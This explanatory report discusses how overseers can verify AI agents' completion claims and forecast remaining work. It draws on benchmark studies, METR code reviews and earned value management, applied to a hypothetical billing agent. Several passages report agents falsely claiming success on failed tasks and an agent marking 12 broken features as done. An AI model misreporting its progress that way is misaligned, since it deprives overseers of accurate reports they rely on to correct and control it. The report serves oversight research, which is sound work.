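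Access to the relevant facts therefore seems to matter more than how critical the reader is. In both tasks the judge could see the files, which are part of the environment state, but they were enough to answer the question only in the second. In the billing service, a model can confirm that invoices have a tax line by reading the code, but it is much easier to check whether the tax is right for a customer who moved during the month by running the service.

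Park and Choi also checked whether the oracle helped by guiding the agent's next idea. When they told the agent whether each change was accepted but gave it no numbers, final sign-ups averaged 110 instead of 113. Most of the benefit seems to come from blocking bad changes, although three runs are too few to rule out some benefit from guidance.

### How far the pilot can be trusted

This was a small pilot with one agent model, one main task and three runs per evaluator. The oracle's perfect record was guaranteed because it accepts only gains. The researchers also chose how strongly each page property affected sign-ups, and a different choice would have changed both the 56% and the 44%. A critic could object that they set up the experiment so that plausible changes fail. The researchers reply that real web experiments look similar, and cite reports that about two thirds of the ideas experts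 find plausible bring no improvement.

The analysis also departed from the registered hypothesis, which counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. By that definition, all three evaluators would have scored 0%, because every useless change that the first two accepted on this task did damage. Park and Choi disclosed the new definition, which makes more sense than the old one, but the result is exploratory.

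The oracle could also misjudge changes. When the agent removed the email confirmation step, sign-ups rose by 7 and the oracle counted this as progress. The judge had rejected the change because it would bring in unverified accounts, and many site owners would agree. Requiring an immediate gain would also rule out useful cleanup and changes that make things worse before a larger improvement.

### How often completion claims are false

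A much larger study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), covers tasks where a program can determine success. It examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench, the benchmark with simulated customers, and 1,730 of the runs failed. Advani classified the closing message of each failed run by searching for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". A human check of 200 runs agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

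The agent claimed to have done what the customer wanted in 616 of the failures, or 36%. This rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before answering, but its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These are shares of failed runs, but an overseer who has just received a completion claim needs to know what share of claims are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim, about 7% of the claims in this data were false (616 out of 8,762). The figure is low because most runs succeeded. Under the same assumption, if half of all runs failed and 45% of those failures ended with a claim, 31% of claims would be false. An agent's completion claims are therefore less reliable on harder work, even if it is no more likely to claim completion after failing.

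Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents handle email, payments and shopping through simulated apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status, and the published counts imply that about 70% of all "success" records were false. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they never recorded a failure. The results show that self-reported status can be very unreliable, but they don't measure how reliable it is in current agents, because the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) are all several generations old.

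The rate on τ²-bench also depended on the kind of task. False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the phone and change its settings. Earlier telecom tests by Wang and colleagues found many false completion claims in the middle of runs. A possible explanation for both results is that the customer replies that the phone still doesn't work, and the agent continues until it fixes the problem or admits that it can't. Advani does not claim that the customer's access caused the low rate. Telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer has this access, it produced only 15 false claims, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways.

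### Model judges and simple classifiers

Advani then asked whether a language model could spot the false claims by reading the transcript. Five judges scored about 300 of the τ²-bench runs under five different prompts, including one with a checklist and one that went through the conversation turn by turn. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65 for distinguishing false claims from real successes. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message, up from 0.576 with it. Judges gave considerably higher completion scores to runs with confident closing language, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

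Giving Sonnet the task's full specification, including the expected actions, did not help (0.632). Unlike the judge in the sign-up experiment, Sonnet had the facts it needed, since a careful reader could have compared the agent's tool calls in the transcript with the correct ones in the specification. The judge that did well on the second sign-up task had only five simple requirements to check, and it may also have been a better model. Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better, but an overseer should test a judge on runs with known outcomes before trusting it, even when the transcript contains all the evidence.

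Much simpler classifiers did better. Advani trained them on counts of the words and word pairs in a run, with rarer ones weighted more heavily. On tasks that were not in the training data, their AUROCs were 0.825 and 0.849, and a small neural network did no better. The classifiers take about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

Advani reports that when each method flags a tenth of the runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of the false claims and the best judge finds only 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that about 45% of the runs in its test were false claims, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. Flagging a tenth of the runs in the judge's test could catch at most 22% of the false claims. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false claims, and by that measure the classifier has a clear but smaller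 advantage.

The AppWorld results are even less informative about judges. Advani reports a best AUROC of 0.54 for judges and 0.95 for a classifier. But every run in that comparison had failed, and the task was to separate agents that claimed success from those that admitted failure. A perfect judge of completion would have rated every run incomplete, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. An overseer can also tell the two groups apart by reading the recorded status.

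A word counter has no access to the environment state either. It learns which words and actions tend to accompany false claims in one setting, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. In the main test, half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. It is useful for choosing which of a thousand customer conversations to inspect first, but a company with one billing service can check that service directly.

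### Passing tests and being finished

An agent's work can pass every test and still need hours of repair. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the repair work still needed on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of its runs.

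METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found that the projects could not accept any of them as they stood, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
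| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with a correct core function but made little difference to the other problems. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a change up to standard. For the four changes that passed all the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the whole task took a maintainer, so a substantial part of the human work remained. These are rough guesses by METR's staff, not by the original developers, and the second estimate rests on only four changes. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

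In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four of the projects' own maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs where the typical human fix is only about 17 lines long. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke unrelated code, and some did not fix the problem.

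Human review is also an imperfect measure. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests. Because the baseline comes from only 47 changes, it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. The maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the rejections probably concerned details on which reviewers differ.

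The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a starker version of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on repairs that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but that length fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. METR considers these estimates less stable because most of the repairs take similar amounts of time and the calculation has to extrapolate.

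Human developers can normally respond to a reviewer, but the agents in both METR studies had one attempt and no such chance. A rejected change may need only one reviewer comment to become acceptable. METR also suspects that better prompts would solve many of the problems. The results therefore measure how much work remained when the agents stopped, not the limit of what they could do.

Newer models still leave a gap, although no direct repeat of METR's comparison is available for them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter criteria than the first version, which Lu and colleagues built. A solution scores zero if it misses any blocker, a criterion that a maintainer would insist on. Other solutions get a weighted score for the criteria they meet. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

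These scores are not acceptance rates. Since no solution can score more than 100%, Opus 5.5 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and the true share is probably higher. The tasks are also deliberately hard, so the scores can't be compared with METR's figures to show a trend.

A blocker can concern code that works correctly. In one task from the first version, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but anyone who later changed where the function sends warnings would have redirected only the first line. The second version adds more criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Cognition found similar gaps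 in human work. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and in one case an automated audit found a security hole in the accepted version.

### Testing the 34 features

At step 600, the billing overseer asks an engineer to write tests for the 34 features marked done. The engineer works from the acceptance criteria without looking at the agent's own tests, keeps the new tests where the agent can't access them, and runs them on the current service. Of the 34 features, 22 pass.

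| | Marked done (34) | Confirmed (22) | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list of 40 | 85% | 55% | +30 points |
| Current list of 50 | 68% | 44% | +24 points |

The overseer should look at the 12 failures before drawing conclusions, because a test may have checked for something that wasn't in the criteria. Real failures may also share a cause. If one rounding error breaks the totals on every kind of invoice, a single fix could restore several features at once, so the count of 12 may overstate the remaining work.

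The 22 features that passed behave correctly in the cases the engineer thought of, but the tests don't measure whether the company's programmers would be willing to maintain the code. If the company wants maintainable code too, it should have someone review a few of the 22. The count is from step 600, and the agent's next change to the tax code could lower it, so the tests should run again at every later checkpoint.

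If writing tests for all 34 features would have taken too much work, the engineer could have tested ten chosen at random. With 22 of the 34 working, an estimate based on ten would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, or four to five features. That is precise enough to cast serious doubt on the agent's claim that all 34 work. The engineer has to choose the sample, because an agent that chooses its own will probably pick features it has already tested.

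## Counting finished work with project-management measures

The overseer knows from the engineer's tests that 22 features work at step 600, but not how many more steps the rest will take. Managers of large projects often make this kind of forecast with earned value management, which compares the planned cost of the finished work with what the project has spent. The method grew out of rules the US Department of Defense set for its programs in 1967, according to *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015). Construction and software companies now use it too.

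### From finished work to a forecast

The method needs three amounts in the same unit, usually money. The budget at completion (BAC) is the planned cost of the whole job. Earned value (EV) is the planned cost of the work finished so far, regardless of what that work really cost. Actual cost (AC) is the amount spent. Dividing earned value by actual cost gives the cost performance index (CPI), the amount of planned work that each unit of spending has bought. If the index stays the same, the final cost will be the estimate at completion (EAC):

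$$\text{CPI} = \frac{\text{EV}}{\text{AC}}, \qquad \text{EAC} = \frac{\text{BAC}}{\text{CPI}}$$

The Project Management Institute's *Earned Value Management* (2026) gives the example of a $100,000 project with $45,000 spent after four months. The finished work was budgeted at $36,000. The cost performance index (CPI) is therefore 36,000/45,000 = 0.80, meaning each dollar has bought 80 cents of planned work, and the projected final cost is 100,000/0.80 = $125,000. Spending alone would show only that 45% of the budget was gone.

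The same numbers give the efficiency the project needs from now on to stay within its budget. This is the to-complete performance index (TCPI):

$$\text{TCPI} = \frac{\text{BAC}-\text{EV}}{\text{BAC}-\text{AC}}$$

The project has $64,000 of planned work left and $55,000 to pay for it, so its TCPI is 1.16. To finish with that money, it would have to get 45% more work out of each dollar than it has so far.

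For the billing service, the overseer can measure budget, cost and earned value in steps instead of money. The plan allows 1,000 steps for 40 features, or 25 steps per feature. The budget at completion (BAC) is therefore 1,000 steps, and the actual cost is the 600 steps used so far. The earned value depends on which features count as finished.

### Rules for giving credit

Project managers choose a rule for crediting work before the work starts. *EVM Process*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, lists the common rules. Under the 0/100 rule, a piece of work earns nothing until it is complete. Under the 50/50 rule, it earns half its value when it starts and half when it is complete. Longer pieces of work can earn credit at milestones, each with its own weight.

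GAO recommends the 0/100 rule only for work that should start and finish within one reporting period. Under this rule, a six-month job would show no progress for five months. This is less of a problem for the billing agent because it takes about 25 steps per feature and is checked every 200 steps. It should finish about eight features between checks, so one half-built feature makes little difference.

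The 50/50 rule is easier to exploit because an agent that started all 40 features and finished none would get credit for 500 of the 1,000 planned steps. The Project Management Institute recommends counting a feature only when it is done and accepted.

GAO also describes a "level of effort" rule, which gives credit as time passes. It is meant for work with no deliverable, such as program management, and GAO advises managers to look closely at any project that uses it for more than 15% of the budget. The rule can show progress when no work has been finished, and so can the EffGen logger's credit for tool calls.

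Some agent benchmarks already use a form of the 0/100 rule. In *γ-Scape* (2026), a simulated world for testing mobile robots, each operation has a fixed weight, such as 1.35 for moving to a place and 1.00 for picking something up. An operation earns either its full weight or nothing, and it can earn the weight only if the operations it depends on had earned theirs at an earlier check. The agent keeps this credit even if it later undoes the work, so the rule is unsuitable for judging a live run.

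The table shows what different rules imply for the billing run. The forecasts use the unrounded index.

| What earns credit | Earned value | CPI | EAC | Steps left after step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 claimed features | 34 × 25 = 850 | 850/600 = 1.417 | 1,000/1.417 = 706 | 106 |
| 22 verified features in full, 12 others at half | 22 × 25 + 12 × 12.5 = 700 | 700/600 = 1.167 | 1,000/1.167 = 857 | 257 |
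| 22 verified features | 22 × 25 = 550 | 550/600 = 0.917 | 1,000/0.917 = 1,091 | 491 |
| 22 verified features, list of 50 | 22 × 25 = 550 | 550/600 = 0.917 | 1,250/0.917 = 1,364 | 764 |
| 22 verified features, list of 50, rate of the last 200 steps | 4 × 25 = 100 in the last 200 steps | 100/200 = 0.50 | 600 + 700/0.50 = 2,000 | 1,400 |

The first forecast matches the speed-based estimate of 106 steps in the activity log because the two formulas are equivalent. Giving half credit to the 12 features that failed the engineer's tests treats them as half built. That could be too low if one small fix would restore several of them, or too high if the agent has to rewrite them.

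The fourth row budgets the same 25 steps for each of the ten features missing from the original plan, which raises the BAC to 50 × 25 = 1,250. The earned value and the CPI stay the same, because finding more work does not change how fast the agent has worked so far.

For the last row, the engineer runs the same tests on a saved copy of the service from step 400, and 18 features pass. The agent has gained only four working features in 200 steps, or one every 50. With 28 features left on the longer list, the forecast is 28 × 50 = 1,400 steps.

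The overseer can allow 400 more steps. Only the first two of the five forecasts fit within that limit. To finish all 50 features in time, the agent would have to do work planned for 700 steps in 400, a TCPI of 1.75. Its CPI has been 0.917 over the whole run and 0.50 recently.

Credit rules have such a large effect on the forecast because they change both the amount of work remaining and the estimated steps per feature. Compared with counting all 34 claims, counting only verified features triples the remaining work on the original list, from 6 features to 18, and raises the average number of steps per finished feature from 17.6 to 27.3. Together, these changes multiply the forecast by 4.6.

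The budget of 25 steps per feature makes no difference to the forecasts. When every feature has the same budget, it cancels out:

$$\text{steps left} = \text{steps used} \times \frac{\text{features left}}{\text{features finished}} = 600 \times \frac{28}{22} = 764$$

The overseer can therefore get this forecast even if the original budget was a poor guess. But the budgets matter when they differ between features. GAO warns about front-loaded plans, which give too much of the budget to early tasks. Finishing those tasks then earns a lot of credit for little work, and the budget shortage shows up only near the end.

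### The schedule index and earned schedule

A project can also be late without being over budget, for example if half the team has not arrived. To measure lateness, managers use planned value (PV), the planned cost of the work that should be finished by now. The schedule performance index (SPI) is earned value (EV) divided by PV. In the Project Management Institute's example, the team was supposed to finish $40,000 of work by month four and had finished $36,000, so the SPI is 0.90.

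When a project ends, all its planned work is finished, so its earned value and planned value both equal the budget at completion. Their ratio, the schedule performance index, is therefore 1 even if the project is a year late. Petter and colleagues cite research by Walter Lipke, which found that the index stops being useful once a contract is about 67% complete.

In 2003 Lipke proposed a fix called earned schedule. It works out how long the work finished so far should have taken under the plan, then divides that by the time it actually took. The result is a time-based index, SPI(t). The table shows an invented project that was planned to take ten weeks, with 10% of the work due each week but only 8% completed.

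| Week | Planned | Finished | SPI | Earned schedule | SPI(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 4 weeks | 0.80 |
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 0.80 | 8 weeks | 0.80 |
| 12 | 100% | 96% | 0.96 | 9.6 weeks | 0.80 |
| 12.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 10 weeks | 0.80 |

The team works at the same pace throughout, but the ordinary SPI rises after week 10 because the plan schedules no more work after that. Dividing the planned ten weeks by SPI(t) always gives the correct finish, 12.5 weeks. Dividing by the ordinary SPI at week 12 gives 10.4 weeks, a date that has already passed. *Project control is not a language task*, a guide for developers of AI agents that report on schedules and budgets, warns that agents tend to write this faulty calculation.

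Earned schedule adds nothing to the billing forecast, because each step counts as one unit of both cost and time. The plan would have reached 22 features at step 550, so SPI(t) is 550/600 = 0.917, the same as the CPI. The two would differ if the overseer had a deadline in hours and the agent spent some of that time waiting for builds or human approval.

### Why projects stay at 90%

Earned value is accurate only if the count of finished work is accurate, and software projects have long gotten that count wrong. A column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM describes programmers who say a task is "about 90%" complete, then say the same the following week. Embarrassed, some move on to 95%, then 97.5%. This pattern is known as the 90% syndrome.

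*Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, 1988) studied the syndrome with a computer simulation of software development, applied to a NASA project. The simulation produced the syndrome through the interaction of two factors: managers had underestimated the work, and they could not measure progress precisely because so little of it was visible.

Abdel-Hamid's later article, *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (1990), found that teams typically measure early progress by the resources they have used, because the work itself is hard to measure. A programmer who cannot tell whether a program is 40% or 50% written can still divide the time spent by the time budgeted. Reported progress then matches the plan even if the work was underestimated, and the error becomes apparent only when the budget has almost run out.

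The article gives figures for one NASA project, which built the software that controlled a satellite's orientation.

| | Planned | Actual | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program size (instructions) | 16,000 | 24,400 | 53% |
| Effort (person-days) | 1,100 | 2,200 | 100% |
| Duration (working days) | 320 | 380 | 19% |

If the managers had divided effort by the original budget, they would have reported 90% after 990 person-days, when the project had used only 45% of the effort it would need. If they had then refused to report more than 90%, they would have repeated that figure for another 1,210 person-days. For the billing run, the same method gives 60% (600 of 1,000 steps), while the tests confirm that 44% of the current list is finished.

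Scope growth explains part of the satellite project's effort overrun. At the planned rate, the 8,400 additional instructions would have taken about 580 person-days, roughly half of the extra effort. The rest came from each instruction taking more work than planned. The delay was much smaller than the effort overrun because managers kept adding staff to meet the launch date.

The column in Communications of the ACM offers another explanation, which is that teams write most of the code in the middle of a project and then spend a long time on unusual cases, testing and repairs. The column models this with a Rayleigh curve, in which the rate of work rises to a peak and then tails off, and says that 90% of the product exists after about half of the total time. That figure depends on when the peak comes. If it comes a third of the way through, as the column also suggests, the curve reaches 90%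 after about 70% of the time, which still leaves nearly a third of the schedule for the last tenth of the product.

Testing also uncovers problems that nobody knew about. A programmer who can list the known gaps still cannot say how long the undiscovered ones will take to fix. An agent that has marked 34 features as finished has the same difficulty, since it does not know that 12 of them fail the engineer's tests.

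### Optimistic plans and biased reports

People also tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports that plans for completing a task normally resemble best-case scenarios. Participants described how things might go badly but largely disregarded those scenarios when making predictions.

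The EAC avoids this problem because it projects from the cost of finished work, so nobody has to imagine the rest of the job. It can still be too optimistic if the list of features leaves out work or the count of finished features is too high.

A status report can be wrong even when the person writing it knows the true state of the project. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, examine bias in both directions. A manager may hide a delay to avoid blame, or exaggerate one to get more time.

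A reader's requests can also bias a progress report. Rainer and Hall, in *Identifying the causes of poor progress in software projects*, collected every mention of progress in about a year of status-meeting minutes from two IBM projects. About 48% of the mentions in one project and 45% in the other described slow or no progress. The leader of the first project told the researchers he wanted to hear about poor progress and was not interested in good progress.

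That project finished in 57 weeks, as planned, whereas the other took 59 weeks instead of 48. The share of bad news was therefore almost the same in the project that finished on time and the one that finished 23% late. Two projects cannot establish a general rule, but these minutes would not have helped an outsider tell which one was in trouble. Rainer and Hall also found that the teams seldom compared actual progress with planned progress, which is the comparison earned value makes.

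### Whether the cost index is steady enough

Even with an honest count, the forecast works only if the CPI stays roughly constant. Defense officials long said that it did, and the usual evidence is a 1993 study, *Cost Performance Index Stability*. In it, Christensen and Heise examined 155 US defense contracts and called an index stable if its highest and lowest values from a given point onward differed by less than 0.2. The index was stable from the 20% completion point in 134 contracts (86%) and from the halfway point in 153.

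Other authors turned this into a rule that the CPI changes by no more than 10% after a contract is 20% complete, which is stricter than the study's condition. Suppose the CPI is 0.95 at the 20% point and falls steadily to 0.80. With a change of 0.15, the index still counts as stable under the 1993 definition, but the forecast for a job with a budget of 1,000 would rise from 1,053 to 1,250.

Petter and colleagues tested three definitions of a stable CPI on 209 more recent contracts. The "range" definition is the one from 1993. The "absolute" definition requires the final CPI to be within 0.10 of the CPI at the given point and at every later checkpoint, and the "relative" definition requires it to be within 10%. The table shows the share of contracts that were stable.

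| Share of the work complete | Range | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 55% |
| 50% | 95% | 76% | 73% |
| 80% | 99% | 96% | 94% |

A manager who uses the index to forecast the final cost needs one of the stricter definitions of stability. Under those definitions, nearly half of the contracts were still unstable at the 20% point, and about a quarter were still unstable at the halfway point.

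These figures may also be too favorable. Like earlier researchers, Petter and colleagues excluded contracts whose budgets had been reset, 165 of the original 822. Excluding them was reasonable because a reset restarts all the measurements, but a project that needs a new budget has probably not followed its old forecast. Nobody can reliably predict at the start which contracts will need a reset.

The index stabilizes later in projects outside defense. Petter and colleagues cite Henderson and Zwikael's study of 45 construction and information technology projects, in which the index often became stable only after 80% of the work was complete. In *Cost performance index stability*, Clayson, Thal and White (2018) found that the index for environmental cleanup projects became stable at 41% of the project's duration.

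When the index moves, it usually falls. In the 1993 study, it declined in 16 of the 18 contracts that became stable at the 20% point. Christensen and Heise therefore treat the EAC as a floor for the final cost. Christensen reports a similar pattern in *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*. A Pentagon review of more than 500 contracts found that a contract over budget at the 15% point was highly unlikely to recover.

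The Navy's A-12 bomber shows how managers can use the floor. When the contract was 48% complete, its CPI was 0.76 and its TCPI was 1.22, so the contractors had to become about 60% more efficient to stay within budget. The government canceled the program in 1991, when its projected cost was $1 billion over the contract price. The official who investigated the failure criticized the program manager for treating the EAC as the most the bomber could cost.

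A single index value also leaves a lot of uncertainty. According to *What CPI = 0.85 Really Means* (2019), a CPI of 0.85 at the 20% point can mean a 54% to 100% chance of overrun, depending on how well the project's cost data predict its future.

### Recent work and the whole run

The cumulative CPI is stable partly because it averages all the work so far, so each new month has less influence than the one before. Christensen and Heise also calculated the index over three-month periods, and found it stable in only 6% of contracts after the halfway point. The cumulative index can therefore stay steady while the current pace changes a lot.

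The billing run has the same problem. At step 400, the CPI was (18 × 25)/400 = 1.125. Over the next 200 steps it was 0.50, and the cumulative figure is the average of the two, weighted by steps:

$$\frac{400 \times 1.125 + 200 \times 0.50}{600} = 0.917$$

The index fell by 0.208 between step 400 and step 600, so it was unstable even by the lenient 1993 definition. If the agent keeps needing 50 steps per feature, the run will end at step 2,000 with a CPI of 1,250/2,000 = 0.625. The forecast of 764 more steps would then be 636 steps too low.

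But the recent rate is based on only four features. If the agent had completed six in the same 200 steps, it would have 26 left at about 33 steps each, and the forecast would be 867 steps instead of 1,400. If it had completed two, it would have 30 left at 100 steps each, and the forecast would be 3,000. The forecast of 1,400 is therefore only a rough estimate. Still, to finish within 400 steps, the agent would have to complete 14 features per 200 steps, far more than the four it completed in the last 200.

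The index also doesn't show why it dropped. Acquisition Talk's *There's no value in earned value management* (2020) quotes the critic Anthony Mersino, who asks how anyone can tell whether a team performed badly or the original estimates were wrong. The billing agent may have slowed down because it left the hardest features until last, or because it keeps breaking old features while adding new ones. In the first case, the forecast depends on how many hard features remain. In the second, the agent might speed up if the overseer had it repair the shared tax code first. The engineer could check by comparing which features passed at steps 400 and 600, not just how many.

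### What carries over to agents

No published study appears to have used earned value to track a running AI agent and checked the forecasts against the outcome. The nearest work estimates costs in advance. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a model that adds up the cost of the language model, human oversight and infrastructure. It includes a factor for rejected work and retries, and another for the growing amount of text an agent has to reread. El-Ramly gives no values for the constants and has not yet tested the model on real projects.

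*A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management* (2026) suggests the reverse, with agents monitoring human projects, writing earned value reports and diagnosing deviations from the plan. The agent benchmark *SkillGen* (2025) comes close to comparing progress with effort. It plots the share of subgoals completed against the number of steps and measures the area under the curve, so an agent that makes progress early scores higher. This works for comparing finished runs, but it does not forecast how many steps an unfinished run still needs.

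An overseer therefore can't use the defense figures to judge how accurate the billing forecast is. A large contract averages the work of many people over several years, while the billing forecast depends on one agent and 22 features. A budget per feature taken from one earlier run could also be badly wrong. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* analyzed coding runs by eight models and found that one run can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

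The choice of unit matters more for agents than for people. If an agent rereads its whole history at each step, and the history grows by the same amount each time, the total number of tokens it has read grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. After 600 of 1,000 steps, it has used only 36% of the tokens, so the last 400 steps will cost nearly twice as much as the first 600. Summarizing the history and discounts for repeated text reduce the difference, but an overseer with a fixed budget should still calculate the index in dollars as well as steps.

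Agent work can also cost much less than the human work around it. El-Ramly cites Anthropic data showing that its coding agent typically costs about $13 per developer per active day, although heavy autonomous use can cost as much as human labor or more. When steps are cheap, a CPI of 0.50 may matter less than the hours an engineer spends testing and correcting the results. An index based on steps leaves those hours out, so the overseer needs to count them separately. In METR's study, even changes that passed every test needed an estimated 26 minutes of human repair.

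Rework is the hardest part to carry over, because an agent can mark a broken feature as done and the count will not show it. GAO suggests planning for expected rework as separate work with its own budget, so that ordinary repairs do not look like an overrun. For the billing service, the tests give a rough estimate of how much rework to expect. The agent ticked 34 features and 22 of them work, so it has needed about 1.55 ticks per working feature. At that rate, the 28 remaining features will take about 43 more ticks. Each tick has taken 600/34 = 17.6 steps, which gives 764 steps, the same as the forecast based on verified features. That forecast therefore already assumes that the agent will keep making mistakes at the same rate, whereas the forecast of 106 steps assumes that it has made none and will make none.

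The timing of verification also affects when the overseer learns of problems. If the overseer relied on the agent's ticks until step 600 and then ran the tests, the CPI would fall suddenly from 1.417 to 0.917, even though the problems had built up over hundreds of steps. Running the same tests every 100 steps would reveal the decline earlier. Features that later break must also lose their credit. If the agent's next 25 steps broke three of the 22 working features and finished none, earned value would drop from 550 to 475 and the CPI to 475/625 = 0.76. The forecast would rise to 625 × 31/19, or about 1,020 more steps.

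## Forecasting the remaining work and deciding whether to continue

The forecasts for the billing run range from 106 to 1,400 more steps, depending on which features count as finished and which part of the run each forecast uses to estimate the pace. The overseer can find out which method to trust by testing them all on runs that have ended.

### Testing an estimator on past runs

Researchers can test an estimator by cutting a finished run at several points, giving the estimator only the information available at each cut, and comparing its answer with what followed. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test language models' forecasts of their own token use. An agent first works through a task with no budget limit. The researchers then show the same model the first turn, the first two turns, and so on, and ask each time how many tokens the rest will take. The model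 gives a range or declares the task impossible. Asking during the original run would have added tokens to the total the model was trying to predict.

The table shows how one forecast performs on a hypothetical rewrite that had 40 features and finished at step 900. The forecast estimates the remaining steps by multiplying the steps used so far by the ratio of unfinished to working features. A positive error means the rewrite took more steps than forecast.

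| Cut at step | Features working | Forecast steps left | Actual steps left | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 300 | 600 | +300 |
| 600 | 30 | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| 800 | 36 | 89 | 100 | +11 |

The average error is +137 steps, which does not represent the error at any of the three cuts. An overseer deciding at step 600 whether to continue a run needs to know the estimator's errors at step 600 across many past runs. If the estimator gives a chance of success, its AUROC at that step should also be calculated only from runs that were still going then.

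The cuts should fall at fixed step numbers, because nobody watching a live run can tell when it is half over. The estimator should also get the feature list as it stood at the cut. If ten features were discovered at step 700, a forecast from step 600 that already includes them will look more accurate than it would have been in practice. For a trained estimator, Ruan and colleagues make sure that no task appears in both the training and the test data.

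The score for a range should reflect both whether it contains the true value and how narrow it is. Lin and colleagues give a range zero if the true amount remaining, $R$, falls outside it. Otherwise the score is $1 - w/R$, where $w$ is the width of the range, with a minimum of zero. If 400 steps remain, a range of 300 to 500 scores 0.5, 380 to 420 scores 0.9, and 450 to 600 scores 0.

In tests of five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse, even the best combination of model and task had the true cost inside the predicted range only 50.2% of the time. In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that went on to fail, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly switched to calling it infeasible in the last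 fifth.

An estimator also has to beat simpler methods. In the warehouse task, where every run lasts 12 turns, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a calculation that assumes spending will continue at its average rate. The models usually predicted the use of warehouse space better, but the calculation was often as good at predicting the use of money.

Counting elapsed steps can be a strong alternative to a trained monitor. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes FailFast, a small monitor trained to predict failure from the task description and the latest eight steps of a software repair. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, FailFast saved 20.4% of the tokens used by an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. A rule that counted only steps saved 11.4% at the same setting. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, both methods caught 34.7% of the failures,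 but FailFast caught them earlier and saved 15.7% of the tokens, compared with 10.9% for the step-counting rule.

The step count did much worse in *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), another test of a small trained monitor. The step count's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for the monitor. But this test compared runs at points where they had spent similar amounts, which removes most of the information in a step count. Length may therefore still be useful, although the result shows that the monitor learned something besides length.

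### Runs that never finished

Leaving abandoned runs out of the record makes the remaining work look smaller than it is. Suppose four runs were still going at step 600. Three finished after another 100, 200 and 300 steps, and the overseer stopped the fourth after 400 more. The finished runs averaged 200 more steps. The fourth needed more than 400, so the average for all four is above 250, and it has no upper limit if the fourth could never have finished. The median is safer because it is 250 however long the fourth run would have taken.

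Wen and colleagues' scheduler has this gap because its history contains only completed tasks. A finishing date based on that history would probably be too early.

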